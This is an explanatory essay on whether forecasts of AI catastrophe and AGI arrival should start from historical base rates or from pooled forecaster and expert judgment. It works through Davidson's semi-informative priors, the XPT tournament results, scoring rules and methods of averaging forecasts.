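# Whether forecasts of AI risk should start from historical base rates or from crowd judgment

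## What the two starting points are and why AI strains both

A forecast of AI risk is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a given disaster, up to and including human extinction. No AI system has yet caused such a disaster, so forecasters cannot calculate the probability by counting past AI disasters, as an insurer counts house fires. They have to start from some other number and adjust it. The two main sources for that number are the historical record of events that resemble an AI disaster in some respect and the pooled judgment of people such as practised forecasters, AI specialists or market traders.

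Pooled judgment varies a great deal with the choice of people. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Superforecasters are generalists who stood out for accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about a year. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a large geopolitical tournament and, according to *Forecasting Tournaments*, put its best performers into elite teams. Domain experts are people the organisers chose for their knowledge of the subject, with or without a forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says both groups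 have a claim to know something about humanity's future, but the superforecasters' claim rests on past accuracy and the experts' on subject knowledge, and neither group had a past case of AI causing extinction to learn from.

Publishing such numbers at least gives people in policy debates a figure to disagree with. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says that people in congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume the risks are big enough to matter but hardly ever state the figure they start from.

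### The outside view and the inside view

Suppose a city plans a new library, and its architects estimate from the drawings, the price of steel and the construction schedule that it will cost $50 million. This is an inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case itself. The city treasurer could instead ignore the drawings and look at what other public buildings cost. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, compared estimated and actual costs for 24 public buildings and found that the final cost averaged 1.36 times the estimate, after adjusting for inflation. Based on that record, the treasurer should expect to pay about $68 million. This is an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases.

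The 24 buildings are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the treasurer takes the figure. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in such a set. If 18 of the 24 had gone over budget, the base rate of overruns would be 75%. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out the procedure in three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, works out how outcomes were distributed within it, and estimates where the new project probably falls in that distribution.

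The first step, choosing a reference class, takes judgment even in construction. A hydroelectric station estimated at $100 million could be classed as a dam or a power plant. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, dams cost 1.96 times their estimates on average and power plants 1.36 times, so the forecast is either $196 million or $136 million. The candidate classes for AI differ from each other much more than dams and power plants do.

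### Four outcomes that people call AI risk

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI risk comes from people answering different questions. Four outcomes come up most often.

| Outcome | What has to happen | One estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% by 2100 | XPT superforecasters (median) |
| AI extinction | AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | 0.38% by 2100 | XPT superforecasters (median) |
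| Existential catastrophe from AI | Extinction, or a collapse from which civilization never recovers | About 10% within a century | Toby Ord, philosopher |
| AI takeover | AI systems take control from humans, whether or not people die | 25% by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes before such AI exists | Samotsvety, a forecasting group |

The first two rows come from the same people in the same tournament, yet the figure changes more than fivefold depending on how the outcome is defined. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than existential catastrophe as a whole. Either takeover or catastrophe could be the more likely, because each can happen without the other. An AI system could seize control and leave everyone alive, or a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen could kill a billion people while humans stay in charge. Part of the gap between Samotsvety's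 25% and the XPT's 2.13% is surely real disagreement, but it is unclear how much, because the two groups answered different questions.

Published comparisons sometimes treat forecasts of different outcomes as forecasts of the same one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a March 2026 figure from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, which gave a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. The paper also lists Ord's one in six, with AI contributing about 10 points, as a probability of human extinction by 2100. But Ord was estimating the chance that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed, which people could survive, and his estimate runs to about 2120. Treating the two figures as answers to the same question makes Ord look more than three times as worried about AI, when some of that difference comes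 from wording.

The time horizon can matter even more. Karger described to Rodriguez a later study of 22 people in two groups, one sceptical of AI risk and one concerned about it. The sceptics put the risk by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. When asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, which included AI halving the population along with a large fall in wellbeing, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. Because the horizon and the outcomes changed together, we can't tell how much each affected the estimates, but "sceptic" seems a poor label for someone who sees a 30% chance of eventual disaster.

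### Where the first number comes from, and what moves it

Once the outcome is fixed, a forecaster has to decide where the starting probability should come from and how much evidence it should take to change it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, connects the two. The forecaster converts the starting probability into odds, multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the disaster is coming than if it is not, and converts the result back into a probability.

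Suppose two people adopt the XPT medians as starting points and then meet evidence that is ten times more likely in a world headed for extinction. The person who started at 0.38% moves to 3.7%, and the person who started at 3% moves to about 24%. Their estimates still differ more than sixfold, even though they agree about the evidence. Enough evidence would eventually outweigh any starting number, but that only helps if people agree on how strong the evidence is, and on AI they mostly do not.

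Historical base rates and crowd judgment overlap. Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from *Superforecasting*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner. To judge whether a particular family, the Renzettis, owns a pet, a superforecaster first looks up the share of American households with pets, about 62%, and only then adjusts for what is known about the Renzettis. The advice at the end of the book, which *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* reproduces, likewise tells learners to consider the outside view. So a superforecaster's estimate already includes some history, and anyone who averages it with a historical base rate counts part of that history twice. Base rates also involve judgment, as the hydroelectric station showed. Crowds also draw on earlier crowds' estimates. The background material that XPT participants received on AI risk listed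 seven previous estimates, and four of them were exactly 5%.

In practice, an initial estimate of AI risk comes from one of four sources. Reference classes give a historical frequency, but someone must first decide which history is relevant. Superforecaster panels pool the judgments of people who have forecast accurately on other subjects. Expert surveys collect estimates from people who know the technology, few of whom have a verifiable forecasting record. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Metaculus resembles a market but belongs with the panels because it collects stated probabilities instead of bets.

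### How to score a probability

Trust in a forecaster ought to depend on results, and a single probability is awkward to grade. If the treasurer gives an 80% chance that the library runs over budget and it does not, the forecast was not exactly wrong. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, give the two standard ones. In both, *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever in fact happened:

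- Brier score = 2 × (1 − *f*)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)
- Logarithmic score = ln(*f*), from 0 (best) down to minus infinity

If the library overruns, the treasurer's *f* is 0.8 and the Brier score is 2 × 0.2² = 0.08. If it comes in on budget, *f* is 0.2 and the score is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28. The logarithmic scores for the two cases are −0.22 and −1.61. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across four years of geopolitical tournaments, which gives a sense of what counts as a real improvement.

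Both rules are "proper", which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 3% chance expects a Brier score of 0.058 if they say 3%, and a worse score of 0.068 if they exaggerate to 10%.

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ at very small probabilities, where most forecasts of extinction fall. If AI did cause human extinction, the XPT medians would get Brier scores of 1.98 for the superforecasters' 0.38% and 1.88 for the experts' 3%, nearly the same despite an eightfold disagreement. The logarithmic scores would be −5.6 and −3.5. A forecaster who had said exactly zero would get a Brier score of 2, which good forecasts on other questions could offset, but a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no other forecasts could offset. Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic rule for existential risks for this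 reason.

They also discuss a proposal to penalise underestimates of such risks more heavily than overestimates, on the ground that complacency does more harm than alarm. They reject it because it would reward people for overstating the risk, and because policymakers can give extra weight to a disaster after they receive an honest probability. That seems right, though it assumes that policymakers will take notice of a 0.4% risk.

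### What AI does to both methods

The outside view needs past cases, and there are none for AI risk. Flyvbjerg, one of its strongest advocates, conceded that the method may fail to predict unprecedented outcomes, and that a reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. His answer was that most projects are new only to the people building them and use technology that others already know well. That is true of a project like a library, but it helps little with machines that might outperform people at most kinds of work. Superforecasters have the same trouble, since their habit of looking up the base rate first works only if there is one. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the XPT, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can forecast rare or unprecedented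 events.

The horizon is a problem mainly for crowds. Superforecasters' track records cover questions of up to about two years, while a forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers 78 years. Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit reliably, and Karger told Rodriguez that researchers do not know how to do it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages. The two versions also gave different sample probabilities, so the format may not explain the whole difference. In the discussion under the institute's announcement, a staff member guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. They probably are, but an effect that large could shrink a thousandfold and still be much larger than the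 difference between 0.38% and 3%.

Waiting will never settle whether the experts' median of 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% was the better forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. Extinction would favour the experts' figure by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be left to use that evidence. If humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, the outcome will favour the superforecasters' figure by 0.9962 to 0.97, a factor of 1.03, which is almost no evidence. Researchers can only score the same people on questions that resolve sooner and hope that skill carries over. By mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the XPT's near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters and experts had done about equally well.

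## The case for starting from historical base rates

The XPT's early results favoured neither superforecasters nor experts. One response is to rely less on anyone's understanding of AI and more on what happened in comparable cases. The argument for this comes mostly from research on planning, where people can check forecasts against outcomes and forecasts based on a project's details have repeatedly been too optimistic.

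### Why knowing the details can make a forecast worse

Flyvbjerg retells a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team of teachers and academics on a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He said about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He already knew this when he made his own estimate, which was in the same range as the others. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

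Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained this kind of mistake by separating two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case itself, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. People rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable. One result is the planning fallacy, their name for the habit of underestimating how long a project will take despite having missed earlier deadlines. Their remedy was the outside view, which they then called the "external approach."

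Part of the problem is that small risks add up. A building opens on time only if no late deliveries, strikes, freak weather or other problems delay it. If ten such problems each have a 5% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 40%, although each looks safe to ignore. Someone who looks up how long similar buildings took doesn't have to list the problems, because those times already include the delays they caused.

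The same arithmetic applies to arguments about AI, and it can push an estimate in either direction. Suppose a story of AI takeover needs six things to happen in turn, each 80% likely given the ones before. The whole story has only a 26% chance, which people who find a vivid scenario persuasive are prone to overlook because every step sounds probable. If there are instead ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one disaster is 40%, as with the building, and people who rebut scenarios one by one are prone to miss this.

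People are also too sure of their estimates. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, when people gave a range they thought was 98% likely to contain the true value, the value typically fell outside it more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature avoided this overconfidence, probably because they often see similar conditions and soon learn what followed, which is practice that nobody forecasting an AI catastrophe gets.

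How far, then, should a forecaster move from the base rate toward their own impression of the case? Kahneman and Tversky's answer depends on how well such impressions predict outcomes:

estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if prediction is perfect. In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and *r* is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If *r* were 0, the best estimate would be the average, 4,000, regardless of what the expert expected.

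This is probably the best argument for starting AI risk forecasts from base rates. Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so no forecaster can show that *r* is much above zero. Forecasters should therefore stay close to the class average, but the difficulty is that someone has to find that average first.

Forecasts made this way will almost never predict anything exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this, arguing that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by raising many false alarms, which they thought was not worth it in most situations. It might be worth it when the outcome is extinction, but that is a reason to act on a small probability rather than to state a larger one.

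### What the record of cost overruns shows

The best-documented evidence comes from transport. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, after adjusting for inflation. Passenger numbers on new railways fell 51.4% short of the forecasts. If these errors had been random, they would have averaged near zero. Better models should have reduced the errors, but cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

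In 2004 the UK Department for Transport began to require an adjustment based on these records. Anyone who wanted an 80% chance of staying within budget had to add 32% to the estimated cost of a road, or 57% for a railway. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the rail figure to a proposed Edinburgh tram line with a base cost of £255 million. This raised the estimate to £400 million, compared with the total of about £320 million that the promoter had allowed.

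Flyvbjerg attributes some of the error to honest optimism and some to deliberate underestimation. Cities compete for national funds, and a promoter who gives a realistic cost may lose to one who doesn't. Past overruns are harder to distort than an engineer's estimate, because they don't depend on the promoter's hopes. People who forecast AI risk have interests too, whether they are raising money to build AI or to prevent disasters. But a base rate protects against motivated reasoning only if the interested party doesn't choose the reference class. Otherwise, a tram promoter could count only the past projects that were cheap.

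All this is good evidence that inside-view forecasts of construction costs were biased, but weaker evidence that reference-class forecasts are accurate. Flyvbjerg described the tram adjustment before anyone could compare it with a final cost, and Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg does cite an experiment in which new college students expected, on average, to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group was first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their expectations were 20% lower, though still too high. In their review *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues note that use of the method has grown while questions remain about its validity and where it applies.

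### Getting a number for something that has never happened

Kahneman and Tversky thought some forecasts could not start from a base rate because the problem was essentially unique. One of their examples was predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia, where an expert would have to rely only on information about that particular case. Predicting when someone will build human-level AI looks like the same kind of problem.

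Tetlock disagrees, based on how superforecasters work. *Superforecasting* ends with advice that treats uniqueness as a matter of degree and recommends looking for comparison classes even when an event seems unlike any other. For example, a standoff between a new Greek government and its creditors is unique in its details, but governments and creditors have had many standoffs. The evidence that this habit improves accuracy is partly indirect. The training that Chang and colleagues tested covered several other techniques as well, so the better scores can't be attributed to comparison classes alone.

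Even a class in which every attempt has failed can yield a probability. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the simplest rule for this kind of problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. Treat each year of AI research as a trial that either produces human-level AI or fails, with the same unknown chance *q* every year. Before the first trial, treat all values of *q* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given *q*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value of *q* gets a weight in proportion to (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and small values dominate. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the weighted average of *q*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

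∫ *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* ÷ ∫ (1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Before any trials the chance is 1/2, and after eight failures it is 1/10. It keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2020 the field had gone 64 years without producing AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance for 2021. The chance of 16 years without AGI from then on is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

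Davidson thinks this estimate is too high. Anyone who used the rule in 1956 would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten, and ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast. The starting probability is so high that the estimate is still too high after 64 years of failure. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. The chance of success in the first ten years is 91% if a trial lasts a year, but 99% if it lasts a month and 83% if it lasts two years.

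### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the idea of counting failures but replaced Laplace's starting point with four inputs that the forecaster chooses:

- The first-trial probability, *p*, is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, and Davidson's central value is 1/300.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The name comes from reading 1/(*n* + 2) as the actual record plus one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Davidson prefers values from 0.5 to 1, and a lower value makes the estimate fall faster.
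- The start date is when the count of failures begins, usually 1956.
- The trial definition fixes what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/*p* + *n*/*v*). With one virtual success this becomes 1/(1/*p* + *n*), and setting *p* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Counting both 1956 and 2020, there were 65 failed years, so with *p* = 1/300 the chance for 2021 is 1/(300 + 65), or about 0.27%. The chance of failing every year from 2021 through 2036 is 364/365 × … × 379/380 = 364/380, so the chance of AGI in that period is 4.2%. The 65 failures make little difference here, since without them the chance for 2021 would be 1/300 instead of 1/365.

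Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a research group's explanation of Davidson's model, gives the first-trial probability as 4%. Davidson's report uses 1/300 as the input, and 4% is the result. Using 4% as the input would give a probability of about 15% by 2036.

Davidson chose *p* by looking at four reference classes. The third column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each value of *p*, with calendar years as trials and one virtual success.

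| Reference class | Value of *p* | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; conservative estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | Above 0.5%; 4%; 12% | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly |
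| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

The first class draws on 11 scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. All 11 succeeded, so Davidson tried to correct for the missing failures in his conservative estimate. The best data are on mathematical conjectures, the class he considers least like AGI. He settled on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 for *p*.

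At *p* = 1/300, the start date and the number of virtual successes hardly matter. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable, gives 4.8%. Using half a virtual success gives 3.6%. The definition of a trial matters much more. Davidson also tries counting a trial each time the total years of work that researchers have put into AI grow by 1%, or each time the computing power behind the largest AI system grows by 1%. Both quantities had been growing fast, so many more trials fit into the years before 2036. His central estimate rises to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power, though the 15% also reflects some weight on a later start date.

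Davidson's headline figure combines all three definitions. He gave each an initial weight of 30%, put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible, and then reduced the weight of any version that had implied AGI was likely by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 (7.5% before rounding) and 20% by 2100. His low figure for 2036 is 1%, which assumes *p* = 1/1,000, gives no weight to computing power and puts 20% on impossibility. His high figure is 18%, which assumes *p* = 1/100, puts most of the weight on research effort and computing power, and uses mostly late start dates. The range reflects his judgment about reasonable inputs and is not a statistical confidence interval.

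These figures are probabilities that AGI arrives, which it could do without causing harm. Estimating the probability of harm requires other reference classes, made up of past catastrophes or similar events. But if extinction from AI requires AGI, Davidson's 20% chance of AGI by 2100 is an upper limit on the chance of such extinction by then. Given his 20%, the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction would imply about a 2% chance if AGI arrives by 2100, and the experts' 3% would imply about 15%.

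### How much depends on the first-trial probability

Critics can fairly object that Davidson's choice of *p* mostly determined his answer. Epoch AI notes that the model depends very heavily on this number, and Davidson agrees that it is the most important input and the hardest to determine. Raising *p* from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the calendar-year estimate from 1.5% to 8.9%. He calls his arguments for the range fairly weak and says that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He also chose *p* in 2021, when he already knew that nobody had built AGI. If that knowledge led him to choose a lower *p*, the model counts some of the failures to build AGI twice and its estimate is too low.

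Davidson counts it as a strength of the model that it makes such intuitive choices explicit, and he uses it to work out what a very low forecast requires. With one virtual success, *p* = 1/300 amounts to believing in 1956 that AGI had an even chance of arriving within 299 years. Even this slow forecast gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. To get down to 1.5%, a sceptic has to defend a figure of about a thousand years instead of 299, because the failures since 1956 don't lower the forecast that far on their own. This seems a good answer to people who treat the long wait as proof that AGI is far off, though it doesn't show that 1/300 is right.

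Davidson also argues against high values of *p*. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible. If they also set *p* at 1/20, the failures up to 2020 would raise that 20% to 52%, which he considers an implausibly large change.

The objection that the result depends entirely on *p* is slightly overstated. Switching from calendar years to computing power raises the central estimate from 4% to 15%, a larger increase than comes from tripling *p* from 1/300 to 1/100.

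Another weakness of the calendar-year model is that it makes AGI most likely in the first year and less likely every year after. Inventions usually depend on earlier ones, so the first years of effort should have almost no chance of success. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must complete several independent tasks, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first century the same. The 4.2% estimate rose to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred, because less of the chance fell in the early decades. These versions assume that nobody knows how many tasks remain. If a forecaster knew that three independent tasks were still unsolved after 64 years of work on each, even Laplace's generous starting point would give less than a 1% chance of AGI by 2036.

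### Rates of events and rates of change

History shows how fast things change as well as how often they happen, so a forecaster can extend a trend instead of starting from a base rate. Both are outside views in the sense that neither needs a theory of how AI works, yet they can lead to opposite conclusions about AI. Inventions that transform nearly all work are rare, which suggests a low chance of AGI in any given decade. But the computing power used to develop AI has grown very fast, and if AGI mainly requires a certain amount of it, extending that growth could suggest that AGI is quite close.

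Davidson deliberately left out trends in what AI systems can do and any estimate of how far the field has come. He accepts that extending a trend works better when people can measure progress toward the goal, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. His model is for forecasters who doubt that anyone can say what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come. It still includes growth in research effort and computing power. When he counts only calendar years, his central estimate is about 4%, so roughly half of his overall 8% estimate comes from that growth.

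Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting England's share of the world market for a new transport technology in the year 2000 by starting from England's current share across many technologies, then adjusting for the long-term trend in its trade.

Trends can also conflict. US income per person has grown at a very steady rate for 150 years, which is a reason to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth. But several models that extend the much longer history of world output predict a large acceleration this century. Davidson mentions both and leaves the question open. Choosing between trends takes the same kind of judgment as choosing a reference class. Trend extension is easier to test, though, and the XPT's resolved questions on AI progress offer one test.

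### The 2021 figures in 2026

Davidson's 8% was an estimate for someone isolated since 1956 who had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He calculated that the figure would fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025. In the simple calendar-year version, if no system meets his definition by the end of 2026, there will have been 71 failed years. The chance of AGI in the following ten years, to the end of 2036, would then be 10/380, or 2.6%, with *p* = 1/300, and 12% under Laplace's rule.

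In the calendar-year version, the estimate for 2036 falls every year that AGI does not arrive, however much AI improves. In 2021 Davidson advised readers to lower his near-term figures because he judged that AI systems were not close to human performance at tasks including scientific research. AI systems now do original research in some fields, so evidence about their abilities is now a reason to raise the figures. The 2.6% follows correctly from 71 years without AGI at *p* = 1/300, but it is almost certainly too low as a forecast made in December 2026.

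## The case for starting from the judgment of forecasters and experts

Unlike Davidson's calendar-year model, people can revise their estimates when AI improves. They can also weigh several reference classes without having to pick one. People disagree and make mistakes, but the case for crowds is that pooling their estimates cancels out many of those mistakes.

### When errors cancel and when they don't

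Suppose 100 residents guess what the city library will cost, and each guess typically misses by $10 million, some too high and some too low. If their errors are independent, the high guesses offset the low ones, and the average typically misses by $1 million. With 400 residents, it would typically miss by $500,000.

Now suppose the residents have all read the same newspaper article, which repeated the architects' $50 million. They will tend to miss in the same direction, and asking more of them won't help much. The general formula is:

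typical error of the average = *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

Here *σ* is one person's typical error, *n* is the number of people, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If *ρ* is 0.2, the average of 100 residents misses by $4.6 million instead of $1 million. The average of a million residents would still miss by about $4.5 million, the same as the average of five residents with independent errors.

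Forecasters of AI risk have read many of the same arguments and one another's numbers, so their errors are surely correlated. A large crowd is therefore weaker evidence about extinction than its size suggests. Nobody can say how strong the correlation *ρ* is, because measuring it requires outcomes.

However much forecasters' errors overlap, the average of their forecasts never has a worse Brier score than the average of their individual scores. If two people give 60% and 90% to an event that then happens, they score 0.32 and 0.02, an average of 0.17, where lower is better. Their pooled forecast of 75% scores 0.125. That is still worse than the 90% forecaster's score, so anyone who could have identified that forecaster in advance would have had no reason to pool.

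### What the Good Judgment Project measured

The Good Judgment Project pooled forecasts and looked for the people who made the best ones. From 2011 to 2015 it competed in a tournament for five university-based teams run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The tournament had nearly 500 questions about world affairs, such as whether the euro would fall below $1.20 within twelve months. Most forecasts looked more than a month and less than a year ahead, and forecasters could update them as news came in. According to *Superforecasting*, the project's pooled forecasts beat the official control group's by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

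Several things contributed to the project's accuracy. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and in the first year the teams were 23% more accurate. The short training course that Chang and colleagues evaluated improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. The project also gave more weight to forecasts from people with better records.

About 60 of some 2,800 volunteers, roughly the top 2%, became superforecasters based on their first-year results. Their average Brier score that year was 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have scored 0.5. Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

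The superforecasters extended their lead, whereas people who reach the top 2% of a coin-flipping contest by luck fall back to average in the next round. About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and forecasters' scores in successive years had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of the later lead came from the project putting superforecasters into teams with each other, which made them better, but luck cannot account for the rest.

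This evidence is better than any available for reference-class forecasts of new technologies. It shows that some people are reliably better than others at forecasting questions that resolve within about a year, and that pooled forecasts are more accurate than most individual ones. There is a separate dispute about whether this skill carries over to small risks spread over many decades.

### How the choice of average changes the answer

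The crowd's estimate depends on how the individual answers are combined. Suppose nine people estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 60%. Real answers are skewed in much the same way, with many small numbers and a few very large ones.

| Method | How it works | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the nine probabilities and divide by nine | 11.5% |
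| Median | Take the middle answer | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Convert each answer to odds, multiply them, take the ninth root and convert back | 1.9% |
| Extremized geometric mean | Raise the pooled odds to a power, here 1.5, to push the result away from 50% | 0.26% |

The highest result is more than 40 times the lowest, even though the individual forecasts are the same. Even without extremizing, the arithmetic mean is six times the geometric mean of odds.

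The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the two most worried of the nine people, whose estimates make up more than four-fifths of the total. The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one of the nine has the correct model of the world and nobody can tell which, because the overall chance of extinction is then the average of the chances under each model.

The geometric mean, by contrast, is sensitive to very low answers. Few people can intuitively tell 0.01% from one in 100 million, but if the least worried person had given the second answer instead of the first, the result would fall from 1.9% to 0.7%. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. An advantage over the arithmetic mean is that the group gets the same result whether it updates on new evidence before or after pooling. If everyone learns something that multiplies their odds by ten, the pooled odds also rise tenfold.

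The median resists both kinds of outlier, which is a good reason for surveys to report it, but it also discards a lot of information. If the four most worried people had all answered 99%, the median would still be 2%. For a policymaker, a group in which nearly half expect extinction is surely different from one in which most people think it unlikely.

Extremizing makes a pooled forecast more confident than the people who supplied it, which makes sense when those people have different evidence. Suppose two doctors each start from even odds that a patient has a disease, run different tests, and each arrive at 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. If the tests are independent, someone who sees both results should multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%. Each doctor was less confident only because each had seen half the evidence. If both had read the same test result, the combined estimate would still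 be 70%. The Good Judgment Project extremized its pooled forecasts for this reason, and *Superforecasting* gives the example of raising 70% to about 85%.

With AI risk, this adjustment can move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose two forecasters both start from a base rate of 0.1%, and each finds independent evidence that raises the figure to 5%. Combining their evidence should give 73%. Extremizing away from 50% with a power of 1.5 would instead lower their shared 5% to 1.2%. The adjustment worked in the doctors' example because the doctors started from 50%. Two people forecasting AI risk never have evidence that independent, so 73% is not a serious estimate of the chance of extinction, but the example shows that nobody can extremize a crowd's forecast properly without knowing the base rate it started from.

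### Averaging a base rate with a crowd

An obvious compromise between history and crowds is to average them. If a reference class suggests 0.1% and a crowd suggests 5%, the arithmetic mean is 2.55%. The geometric mean of odds is about 0.7%:

√(0.001/0.999 × 0.05/0.95) = 0.00726, which as a probability is 0.72%

Someone who wants a low number and someone who wants a high one could both claim to have split the difference.

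Either result may also include the base rate twice. Suppose the members of the crowd started from the base rate of 0.1%, as superforecasters learn to do, and ended at 5%. They then judged that everything else they knew raised the odds of extinction by a factor of about 53. Taking the geometric mean with the base rate cuts that factor to about 7, the square root of 53. If the crowd weighed its evidence correctly, 5% was the right answer and averaging made the forecast less accurate.

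If forecasters overreact to the details of a case, that is a good reason to move the crowd's estimate toward the base rate, as Kahneman and Tversky's formula does. But the size of the correction should come from data on how much forecasters overreact. Averaging the base rate and the crowd's estimate gives them equal weight only because there are two numbers. It would be better to ask each forecaster for a starting number and adjustments separately, and then debate the adjustments.

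### Why ask experts at all

An intelligent person could research the Good Judgment Project's questions from the news. Questions about AI may be harder for non-specialists. A specialist may know that researchers are about to overcome an obstacle that looks permanent to outsiders, or that a celebrated result depends on a trick that won't generalise.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveys AI researchers, gives two further reasons in its *FAQ* on its methods (2025). First, a survey can show that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, even if the respondents forecast badly. People have often assumed that none do, which would be reassuring if true. Second, governments already act on guesses about AI whenever they decide to hurry or restrain it, and the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

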